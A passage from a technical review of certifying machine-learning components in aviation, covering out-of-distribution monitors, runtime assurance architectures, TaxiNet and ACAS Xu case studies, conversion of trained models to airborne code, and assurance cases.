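This formula measures each difference relative to the feature's normal variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image that differs from the mean by 4 in the first feature and 5 in the second has D = √(16 + 1) = 4.1. An image that differs by 1 and 10 has D = √(1 + 4) = 2.2, so it is less unusual even though its features are farther from the mean in absolute terms. A related method, deep support vector data description (SVDD), trains a network to map familiar images close to a central point and measures the distance from that point. However, a runway detector may keep only the features that helped it find runways, so a straight road with a painted centreline could produce almost the same features as a runway.

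Reconstruction error measures how much an image changes when an autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses it into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Developers train the autoencoder on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly. Dense fog can defeat this method because a nearly uniform grey image is easy to rebuild, so the error may be small even though the runway is no longer visible.

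*Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Koutsoukos) describes monitors based on autoencoders and support vector data description (SVDD), and lists an airport image data set among those used to evaluate them. The monitors use conformal prediction to decide how unusual an image's score is. If 9 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is (9 + 1)/1,000, or 1 per cent. A system that raises an alarm when the p-value is 1 per cent or below will do so for at most 1 per cent of familiar images on average. The share of unfamiliar images it catches still depends on how well the score separates them from familiar ones.

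Engineers can also base the threshold on the model's performance. Brat describes NASA work in which researchers built a series of test sets at increasing distances from the training data and looked for the point where performance dropped. A monitor with its threshold near that point would accept unfamiliar inputs that don't degrade performance.

A system can compare the model's output with a satellite position or with readings from a radio altimeter or an inertial sensor, which measures the aircraft's acceleration. This check does not depend on whether the image is familiar, so it can catch a wrong answer on an ordinary image if the other source is accurate enough to reveal a dangerous error.

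### A good score and too many alarms

Researchers usually score OOD detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. A detector that easily separates runways from pictures of cats may fail to separate European runways from desert ones.

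AUROC also does not account for how rarely unfamiliar inputs occur in service. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar approaches and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of familiar ones. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, its AUROC is about 0.998. Yet if only one approach in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about 91 per cent of its alarms will be false.

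| In 100,000 approaches | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are true. Engineers could raise the threshold until half the alarms were true, but under the same assumptions the detector would then catch only 79 of the 100 unfamiliar approaches.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image would be worse. An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers the last three nautical miles in 77 seconds. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 2,300 images, of which about 23 would raise false alarms.

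The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only switches the system to satellite guidance, losing the camera on 1 per cent of approaches may do little harm. If each alarm makes the crew abandon the landing, crews will fly 999 unnecessary go-arounds for every 95 justified ones. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, preliminary recommendations from NASA, accept that a more safety-critical monitor may have a higher rate of false warnings. A higher rate is more suitable for automatic switching than for crew warnings, because crews may stop reacting after seeing more than ten false alarms for each true one.

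### Simplex and ASTM F3269

A monitor needs something to switch to. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simpler baseline controller takes over when necessary to keep it safe. Brat and Pai call monitoring combined with a response "runtime assurance" and divide it into four functions:

- Input assurance supplies the monitor and the backup with trusted data.
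- The monitor checks the complex function's inputs, outputs or internal computation, or the state of the aircraft.
- The switch disconnects the complex function and engages the backup.
- The backup keeps the aircraft safe, possibly with reduced capability.

Conventional engineering already uses this pattern. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on military aircraft warns a pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. Satellite receivers use redundant measurements to detect faulty signals. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto-GCAS contains no machine learning. The record of Auto-GCAS supports the architecture but does not show how well a monitor would catch a neural network's errors.

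ASTM International published the pattern as a standard practice, F3269. Its 2017 edition covered uncrewed aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. Designers must develop the monitor, switch and backup to the assurance level that the system safety analysis requires. The backup must be available when the system selects it, exactly one source must control the output at any time, and the design must handle delays and sudden changes during switching.

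*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a further aim of letting manufacturers change the complex function as operations evolve, without recertifying the aircraft, if the FAA accepts monitors developed to the standard. Retraining a network would then cost much less, but only if the old monitor also caught the new network's errors.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. Image-based OOD detectors are often no easier to verify. An autoencoder, for example, is itself a neural network trained on images, so using one as a monitor adds a second learned component to assure. A comparison with a satellite position is much closer to the simple, conventionally assured function that the architecture needs.

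### TaxiNet

TaxiNet became the best-known aviation test of these ideas. It uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Researchers have used different versions, including one with about 100 layers in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), so a result for one version may not apply to another.

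Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace surrounded a taxiing network of this kind with four monitors:

- The preferred monitor estimates the distance from the centreline from satellite velocity measurements.
- A conventional vision program looks for the painted line. It takes over when satellite data are missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the satellite monitor's position.
- An inertial monitor works from acceleration when the other two are unavailable, starting from the last good estimate.
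- A confidence monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and helps the system resume normal operation after a temporary intervention.

The system can continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. Suppose an aircraft at 25 knots heads 5 degrees away from the centreline, the system takes one second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 1.5 metres per second every second. If it does not steer back, it will drift 5.9 metres sideways before stopping. To stay within 8 metres of the centreline, the system must order a halt before the aircraft is more than 2.1 metres off. At half the speed, the drift is only 1.8 metres, so the system can wait until the aircraft is 6.2 metres off.

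To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe both times. These trials show that the switching works, but a few chosen scenarios cannot establish how often the monitors would miss a failure.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested a monitor that checks neuron values inside a 24-layer version of TaxiNet. They searched for patterns in these values associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When one appears, the monitor rejects the image and the system takes another. The system aborts after too many rejections in a row.

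The researchers divided the network's outputs into five position classes and three heading classes. The monitor accepted 9,125 of 11,108 test images. Among accepted images, the network chose the right position class in 65.8 per cent, up from 62.4 per cent for all images, and the right heading class in 76 per cent, up from 70 per cent. By the published counts, the monitor rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 images whose heading the network misclassified, along with 840 whose heading it classified correctly. The network still chose the wrong heading class for about a quarter of accepted images, although some of these errors were probably small, since an output just across a class boundary counts as wrong.

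They then calculated how these errors would affect taxiing. They replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities for each misreading, and used a model checker to follow the aircraft step by step. The monitor lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway, and the probability of an abort was very small.

The abort figure depends on the doubtful assumption that each new image has the same 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, whatever happened to the previous one. On that assumption, the chance of reaching the published limit of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. In fog or glare, however, each image will resemble the last, so aborts could be far more common. The analysis also assumes that the distribution of images never changes, so it does not cover the unfamiliar conditions that an OOD detector is meant to detect.

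*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines a monitoring architecture with statistical analysis aimed at EASA's assurance objectives.

### When the model and monitor fail together

Suppose a network fails on one approach in 1,000, and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, an undetected failure occurs on one approach in a million. Now suppose a tenth of the network's failures come from conditions that also blind the monitor. The probability becomes

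0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. Improving the monitor so that it misses only one in a million of the other failures would hardly change this result, because the shared failures dominate.

Such causes are easy to find in taxiing. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) includes invisible or obscured centreline markings in its hazard analysis. These markings could mislead both TaxiNet and the conventional vision program in Cofer's design. Because the vision program also corrects the satellite monitor's position, and either can supply the inertial monitor's starting point, one bad reading could affect all three and reduce the protection gained from using different algorithms.

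Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitor and the backup keep working in conditions that make the complex function fail. This is difficult to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of network failures escape the monitor, engineers need about 300 independent failures, all of them caught. At one failure per 1,000 approaches, that takes about 300,000 approaches. By the 3/n rule, testing the network and monitor together to the same limit of one undetected failure per 100,000 approaches also takes about 300,000 approaches.

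Engineers can reduce the number of flights needed by causing failures deliberately, as Cofer's team did. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on how closely the planted causes match the natural ones. A monitor that catches every failure caused by afternoon light may still miss those caused by worn paint.

### Storing the network's known errors

Engineers can find a collision-avoidance network's errors before installation by comparing it with the original table, which gives the right advice. They can then store the correct answers beside the network, so it does not need a monitor to estimate when it is wrong. Christensen and colleagues describe such a hybrid, which Damour and colleagues proposed for ACAS Xu in 2021.

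Damour and colleagues verified networks against the table box by box, for part of the problem. Each proof covered every value within a box, and they stored the table entries for every box they could not confirm. In flight, a check module determines whether the current encounter falls in a stored box. If it does, the module returns the table's advice, and otherwise it runs the network. The two best configurations needed only 162 and 39 kilobytes of stored entries, alongside networks of about 122 and 218 megabytes.

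Christensen and colleagues (2026) call this combination a Safety Net and built it for the simplified systems HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They trained each network on every point of a fixed grid because it only had to memorise a known function. They then tested it on the same points and stored those where it was wrong. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each about 1.05 megabytes.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
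|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

A Safety Net can be correct even if its network is poor, but it then needs a larger table of corrections. In the study, three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons gave the best balance. On a workstation processor, HorizontalCAS took about 20 microseconds per answer and VerticalCAS about 46, while the real systems update about once a second.

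The combination gives the correct output at every grid point, so its generalisation gap there is zero. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation more strongly than a statistical bound would. But real encounters fall between grid points. The system rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate between several, and the guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for a full circle of bearings, so if they are evenly spaced, rounding can put an intruder's bearing off by up to 4.5 degrees.

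The memory saving is also less impressive than it appears, because Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4,096 MiB needed for a table-based ACAS X, which is a far larger problem than HorizontalCAS or VerticalCAS. A plain array that stores one byte of advice for each grid point would take 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS. It would give the same advice as the Safety Nets in less memory, without any learned component. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but storing two pieces of advice in each byte would reduce the VerticalCAS array to 17 MiB.

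A Safety Net could save more memory on the full ACAS Xu, which has an estimated 1.2 billion grid points per network. If the full system also needed 40 networks and had the same error rate as HorizontalCAS, the corrections would occupy about 2.2 gigabytes even at the compact format's 13 bytes each, compared with 48 gigabytes for the plain array. That would still exceed the 512 megabytes of a recent flight management computer. The method also does not apply to a runway detector, which has no lookup table.

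### Functions with no safe fallback

One objection to runtime assurance is that some functions have no safe backup. A taxiing aircraft can halt, but halting can be dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land, so Cofer's design tries to avoid unnecessary stops. In collision avoidance, "no action" may be the worst advice. An uncrewed aircraft landing in fog with little fuel and no satellite navigation may have no fallback if its runway detector fails.

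Brat and Pai ask applicants to verify that the backup can take over safely from any state in which the monitor might invoke it. For some functions, engineers can do this by restricting the operation. For example, they could allow the camera to guide a landing only while satellite guidance is available and the aircraft has enough fuel for another approach. This makes the system less useful because it can no longer guide a landing where only the camera works.

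*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Simplex in which engineers don't have to verify the baseline controller in advance. Instead, the system checks during operation that a safe sequence of backup commands exists before it accepts the advanced controller's next command. If the check fails, it follows the last sequence that passed. The paper applies this design to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. The safety proof depends on a model of how the aircraft move, and the system must start with a safe plan.

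Neither solution provides an alternative when only the network can perform the function. A monitor can still warn that the network has failed, but the consequences of the failure remain. The applicant has to either show that the network itself is reliable enough or give up the function.

### Can a monitor lower the model's assurance level?

ASTM F3269-21 supports using runtime assurance (RTA) with functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance, but it warns that the designer "should not use RTA as a substitute for poor complex function design". Brat and Pai take the stricter view that a monitor does not relieve the developer of any assurance duties for the complex function, and that the assurance level of the monitoring must match the risk it controls and be at least as high as that of the function.

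The argument for giving the model a lower assurance level is that a verified backup limits the harm, however badly the model behaves. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove more about neural networks. Applicants would gain little from this architecture if every model still needed full assurance.

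The calculation with shared failures supports Brat and Pai. The rate of undetected failures is proportional to the network's failure rate, so if less careful development raised the network's rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the undetected rate would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Frequent failures would also frustrate the crew and make the backup part of normal operation. Less careful development seems reasonable only if the monitor can detect every dangerous state of the aircraft, whatever caused it, and the backup can recover from all of them.

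Authorities will have to settle this question for each design. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the aviation literature gives relatively little guidance on how architecture affects the allocation of safety requirements. EASA does not allow assurance levels to be lowered within an AI/ML constituent, so an applicant who wants credit for a conventional monitor would probably have to place it outside the constituent.

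### Maturity of monitors and fallbacks

| Method | Maturity step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring ODD limits | 3 | EASA includes it among the constituent's requirements |
| Model confidence as an OOD detector | 2 | Airbus landing images in fog |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | General image recognition |
| Deep SVDD and reconstruction error | 2 | Koutsoukos, airport images |
| Rules based on neuron values | 2 | Păsăreanu and colleagues, taxiing |
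| Checks of a network against other sensors | 2 | Cofer, taxiing |
| Runtime assurance with a verified backup | 3 | ASTM F3269 |
| Black-Box Simplex | 2 | Mehmood and colleagues, F-16 collision avoidance |
| Hybrid networks and Safety Nets | 2 | Collision avoidance |

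## From the trained model to airborne code

Engineers usually test a model, calibrate its confidence and prove its properties on a workstation, inside a training framework such as PyTorch or Keras. The aircraft runs a different program on a different processor. The frameworks are unsuitable for flight because their developers did not follow safety-related programming practices, and because the code is large, depends on several outside libraries and runs on full operating systems such as Linux (Nesti, 2026). A team therefore exports the trained model to a file, converts the file into code and compiles that code for the aircraft's computer.

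Any of these steps can change the model's outputs. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA expects applicants to document every transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If the manufacturer later changes the processor or the development tools, it has to analyse which evidence still holds.

### How conversion changes an answer

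Export can change a model because frameworks use the same name for different operations. Many image networks contain max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. When the windows do not fit the image exactly, the framework pads the edges. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) points out that Keras pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads opposite edges equally. With windows of two, the row 1, 5, 2, 8, 3 becomes 5, 8, 3 in Keras and 1, 5, 8 in PyTorch. Both results have three numbers, so a converter that applies the wrong convention may give no error message.

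Rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a detector reports a runway when its score exceeds 1.00, the score is the sum of 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, and the computer rounds to three significant digits after each operation. If it adds the numbers in that order, the score is 1.00 and the detector doesn't report a runway. If it adds the two small numbers first, the score is 1.01 and the detector reports one.

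- Adding from left to right, the computer rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then does the same again. The score is 1.00, and the detector reports nothing.
- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.008, and the computer rounds 1.008 to 1.01. The detector reports a runway.

Real computers keep more digits, but 16-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0004 to 1 twice causes the same problem.

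Compilers can also change the rounding. Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which calculates x × y + z with one rounding instead of two. In three-digit arithmetic, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0 if the computer rounds the product first and 0.0001 if it uses the fused instruction. The same source code can therefore give different answers under different compiler settings.

Developers often deliberately reduce the precision of a network's numbers through quantisation, which stores them as small integers multiplied by a fixed step. This saves memory and can save time. With 8 bits for the range from −1 to 1, the step is 1/128, so weights of 0.173 and 0.174 both become 22 steps, or about 0.172.

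### Exact and approximate semantics preservation

Semantics preservation means that the implemented model keeps the behaviour that engineers verified in the trained one. In its exact form, the implemented model f₂ gives the same output as the trained model f₁, down to the last bit:

f₂(x) = f₁(x).

In its approximate form, the outputs may differ slightly, provided the implemented model still meets every requirement the trained model met. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) relates the two forms to how much of the computation a model's description specifies.

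| Level | What the description specifies | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mathematical formulas | Number formats |
| 1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result exceeds their range | Order of operations |
| 2 | Every addition and multiplication in order, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials | Fused instructions and temporary storage |
| 3 | The hardware that performs each operation, and the rounding rule | Nothing |

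Matching a training framework at level 3 can take a lot of work, because engineers may have to reverse-engineer one version of a product that changes regularly. The alternative is an error budget, which allows the conversion to use up any margin by which the trained model beats its requirement. For example, an early version of Airbus's helicopter weight estimator had a mean absolute error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07. If the conversion changes no output by more than 0.017, the mean error cannot exceed the limit.

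The team calculated such a tolerance for each performance measure and kept the smallest, 0.008, which came from R², the share of the variation in true weights that the model accounts for. The formula seems to give too large a tolerance because it uses the model's average signed error, only 0.017 in size, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the conversion made every overestimate larger and every underestimate lower, nothing would cancel, and the formula would have to use the mean absolute error of 0.053, which would reduce the tolerance to about 0.003.

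The table shows how far different number formats moved the outputs of the weight estimator and of a small network that calculates aircraft loads.

| Number format | Largest change, weight (tolerance 0.008) | Largest change, loads (tolerance 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, C code on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16 (also 16 bits, but less precise) | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
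| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The paper marks two formats as failing even though their published change of 0.01 is within the tolerance, perhaps because it truncated the figures. If the tolerance were 0.003, ordinary 16-bit floating point would be borderline for the weight estimator, but the change from the 32-bit code would still be thousands of times smaller than the tolerance.

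These are the largest changes observed on test data, not proven limits. The weight estimator had 4,288 test samples. Even if they were independent, the 3/n rule would show only that the output changes by more than the tolerance for fewer than about 1 input in 1,400. But engineers could compare two versions of a model on millions of unlabelled inputs, because the comparison does not require correct answers. Valot and colleagues note that EASA's objective limits this check to the test set, which they think may be insufficient.

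### An unambiguous description and traceable code

The draft standard ED-324 places a model description between training and implementation. This description contains the network's structure and weights but nothing about how the team trained the network. The usual format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which most frameworks can export. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* lists 18 versions of the ONNX operation set by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. ONNX defines the mathematics of these operations, with some details missing, but not what happens when a number is too large for its numeric type.

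Gauffriau and colleagues preferred NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format), which has a human-readable text form and a more formal specification, but few tools support it. The SONNX working group is instead preparing a safety profile for ONNX, described in *SONNX* (Jenn, 2026). Critical Software is contributing machine-checked definitions of individual operations, and *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* covers a subset of them. The Airbus weight-estimator team objects that such rigid definitions prevent engineers from optimising the code for particular hardware. This is a real drawback for a large vision network, but a small one can usually do without the optimisation.

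A code generator then turns the description into source code. ACETONE, a research tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, writes plain C for each layer. A reviewer can trace each loop to a layer and each array of numbers to the weights in the description. This restores the part of DO-178C's traceability that links code to design, but individual weights still can't be traced to requirements.

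If engineers divide a network between a processor and a programmable chip, the software and hardware parts follow separate standards. Each part can pass its own checks while the combination gives wrong answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore say that engineers must assess how faithfully the integrated implementation reproduces the trained model. Repeating the accuracy and robustness tests on the target computer is the most direct check, and it also catches compiler errors that a review of the source code would miss.

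### Bounding the execution time

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest a program can take on a given processor. Measurements show only the longest time observed. Static analysis tools such as OTAWA calculate an upper limit on the WCET from the compiled program and a model of the processor. Simple networks suit this analysis because their loops have fixed lengths and they perform almost the same operations for every input. Engineers fix the memory layout and the order of operations in advance.

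Multi-core processors make the calculation harder. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, extend the generator to distribute layers among cores on a fixed schedule. Suppose one layer takes 2 milliseconds and feeds two layers that take 4 milliseconds each. Both of these feed a final layer that takes 2 milliseconds. One core needs 12 milliseconds. Two cores need 10 if sending the first layer's result to the other core takes 2 milliseconds and sending a middle layer's result takes 1. If both cores compute the first layer, they avoid the longer transfer and finish in 9.

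A network whose layers form a single chain gains nothing from multiple cores unless developers first split some of the layers. The cores also share memory, so one may have to wait while another uses it. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues leave this interference out of their study and add a margin to each execution time, so the total is a valid bound only if the margin is large enough.

### The helicopter weight estimator

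Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor. Operators instead use a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show when mechanical parts need replacing. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, trained a network on records from Airbus's in-service fleet and ran it on two avionics processors. They assume the function needs level C.

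At take-off, the model receives 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. Software scales each of these 350 numbers to between 0 and 1, so that altitudes in thousands of metres do not outweigh speeds in tens of metres per second. The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), which works through the moments in order and carries a memory c from one to the next:

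cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ.

Here f sets how much of the old memory remains, g is the new information, and i sets how much of it to add. One pass runs forwards in time and another backwards, and a final layer combines their outputs into a weight.

A standard LSTM calculates f and i with exponentials, which are slow, and the model's original design put no upper limit on g. The team replaced these functions with a clamp, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The memory can then grow by at most 1 at each of the 25 steps, so it never exceeds 25. A verifier using interval arithmetic confirmed that the intermediate values fit the chosen number formats. Because the clamp changes the model, developers may need to train the model further to recover its accuracy.

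| Measure | Requirement | Result on 2,110 test samples | 99% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% | Below 2% |
| R² | Above 80% | 84.9% | Above 82.8% |

For a 5-tonne helicopter, the mean error would be about 95 kilograms, roughly one passenger. The requirements do not limit the largest error or treat underestimates as worse than overestimates. Both omissions matter for terrain warnings, because a system that underestimates the helicopter's weight may overestimate how well it can climb. In the early version of the model, the largest error was about ten times the mean.

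The team redrew the network in Scade, a design tool with a qualified code generator, and engineers compared the drawing with the ONNX description by inspection. The weights are in a separate data file, which the computer checks for corruption before it runs the model. Developers can retrain the network and replace only this file if the new weights stay within a stated size limit, but they would still have to repeat the accuracy tests.

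The team had argued for a tolerance in 2025, but this time it required exact replication. That was probably easier with the clamped model, which needs only additions, multiplications and comparisons. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format reproduced the trained model's outputs bit for bit on the test set. The ninth used fused multiply-add, and the same compiler produced an exact match when a stricter setting disabled that instruction. Some of the matching versions use 16-bit integers, so they can match only a reference model that also uses them. Accuracy measured on a 32-bit model would not automatically apply to those versions.

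The model had to run in less than 1 millisecond. The team measured its speed on both processors and considered timing no obstacle, but the paper does not include the worst-case timing calculation, which would account for delays from caches and other cores. The planned system also needs a detector for unusual inputs, which the team has not yet developed together with the estimator. That detector uses unsupervised learning, which ED-324 does not cover. Valot and colleagues call their results a good starting point for certification, which is fairer than the paper's claim that the implementation is suitable for critical functions.

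### Learned surrogates

A learned surrogate imitates an existing calculation, often because the original is too slow or too large for the aircraft's computer. The ACAS Xu networks are surrogates for a table, and Collins Aerospace has built a compact network to replace a computationally demanding algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes. Grihon's *Surrogate Models at Airbus* describes wider use in engineering, where surrogates replace slow simulations. Surrogates can also provide information that the original does not. At Airbus Helicopters, de Champeaux, Polette and colleagues trained a surrogate of a cockpit alerting system to show how close the aircraft is to an alert, whereas the original gives only the alert.

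Because the original supplies a reference answer for any input, engineers can add up the errors. Suppose an approved braking-distance calculation is accurate to within 50 metres, its surrogate stays within 20 metres of it, and conversion to airborne code changes the surrogate's result by at most 0.01 metres. The total error is then at most 70.01 metres. Conversion adds almost nothing to this total, so engineers should spend most of their effort showing that the 20-metre limit holds between test points as well as at them.

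*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a 2025 talk, applies static analysis to such a model. Hypersafety properties relate several runs of a program, for example by requiring that a heavier aircraft never gets a shorter braking distance when everything else is equal. Gabreau and colleagues presented a paper in 2026 on implementing and certifying surrogates in avionics. The weight-estimator team describes that paper's approach to performance and stability as similar to its own, but considers the paper's requirements for robustness and stability less complete.

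### Vision networks and graphics processors

Suppose a runway detector needs 5 billion multiplications per image and one processor core performs a billion a second. Each image would take five seconds to process, and an aircraft at 140 knots would travel 360 metres in that time. Four cores would still need at least 1.25 seconds. Large vision networks therefore need graphics processors or other accelerators, which Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say aviation is not yet ready to install. They recommend multi-core processors for small and medium-sized networks, though memory is also a limit.

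Gauffriau and colleagues showed how difficult it is to predict a network's running time on an NVIDIA Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor. They divided a network into three parts with a fixed schedule and ran it ten times. The first layer always took about 0.32 milliseconds, but the whole network took between 16 and 54 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, so the slowest run would have missed at least one image. They regard such processors as black boxes for which nobody can guarantee a worst-case time.

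The numerical results were more reassuring, differing from PyTorch's by about 0.0000001 on average over 100 random inputs. But the team could not determine which convolution algorithm PyTorch used, and NVIDIA does not publish the details of its own algorithms. Without these details, engineers cannot plan for exact replication and have to rely on an error budget.

For a detector, the team can move the corners of each box by the permitted error in the worst direction and count how many detections then overlap the true runway too little. Small boxes are the most sensitive to this error. If conversion makes a correct box of 7 by 16 pixels one pixel narrower and shorter, the overlap falls to 80 per cent, while a box of 140 by 140 pixels keeps 99 per cent. The team should therefore set the tolerance using distant runways, which have the smallest boxes.

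Running several networks and voting on their outputs, as some safety guidance suggests, increases the computing load. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) stresses that such a system must also produce its answer on time. A simple timer can discard late answers and switch to satellite guidance where available.

### Maturity of the implementation methods

| Method | Maturity step | Basis |
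|---|---|---|
| Showing that conversion does not degrade the model | 3 | EASA sets an objective for it |
| Repeating tests on the target hardware | 3 | Part of EASA's W-shaped process |
| Exact replication | 2 | Helicopter weight estimator |
| Replication within an error budget | 2 | Weight and loads models |
| ONNX as a model description | 2 | Weight and loads models |
| Safety profile for ONNX | 1 | Working group's initial results |
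| Generated C code that traces to the description | 2 | Loads model |
| Worst-case execution time analysis | 3 | DO-178C expects it at levels A to C |
| Fixed schedules for several cores | 1 | General image networks |
| Quantisation to 16-bit integers | 2 | Weight and loads models |
| Fixed schedules on graphics processors | 1 | General network, without a guaranteed time |

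## Assurance cases and the first approval projects

By the end of the W-shaped process, a team's evidence about its runway detector includes an ODD table, coverage figures, test results, perhaps some proofs, and a comparison of the airborne code with the trained model. Someone must still explain why this evidence makes the detector safe enough to install. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim, usually that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain began to require such cases from operators of offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

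Under DO-178C, the applicant shows that it has met each objective on a list, but nobody has to explain why meeting them all is enough to make the software safe. In an assurance case, the applicant writes down that reasoning for one product, and a reviewer can challenge it. Lists apply equally to all applicants, auditors know how to check them, and the older ones have decades of service experience behind them. They work less well when nobody knows which objectives are sufficient, as with learned components. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* describes a growing consensus in favour of assurance cases among groups writing standards for autonomy, and notes that applicants have already used them for other novel aviation systems.

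### Notation and methods

Engineers often draw the argument in goal structuring notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and others developed at the University of York in the 1990s. A rectangle contains a goal, a claim that needs support. A parallelogram contains the strategy for dividing the goal into smaller ones, and a circle at the bottom contains an item of evidence. Other shapes mark context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means that the goal still lacks support, which is useful in arguments about learned components.

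Christensen and colleagues describe a GSN argument for the ACAS Xu hybrid, which combines networks with stored corrections. The argument maps the evidence to the learning-assurance objectives of the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard. Its central claim is that engineers have checked the requirement exhaustively, because the original table is the specification and the hybrid agrees with it everywhere. The argument does not establish that the table's advice is safe, which needs separate evidence.

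Most learned components have no such table. In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues at York published a general method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It covers the part of a safety case that concerns the learned component, and supplies a GSN pattern for each of six stages. For the runway detector, they would look like this:

1. Scoping. The team describes the detector's role and surroundings, and takes over the safety requirement that the system-level analysis gave it, such as at most one missed runway in 10,000 approaches.
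2. Requirements. Engineers turn this into performance and robustness requirements that they can test, such as a limit on the error in each corner in haze.
3. Data. They specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the images must be, and justify the claim that the collected images qualify.
4. Learning. Developers justify their choice of model and training method, and test the result on data they kept aside.
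5. Verification. Engineers test the model on further data that the developers have not seen, and add formal proofs where these are feasible.
6. Deployment. The team integrates the model, tests it in the system and plans how to detect broken assumptions in operation.

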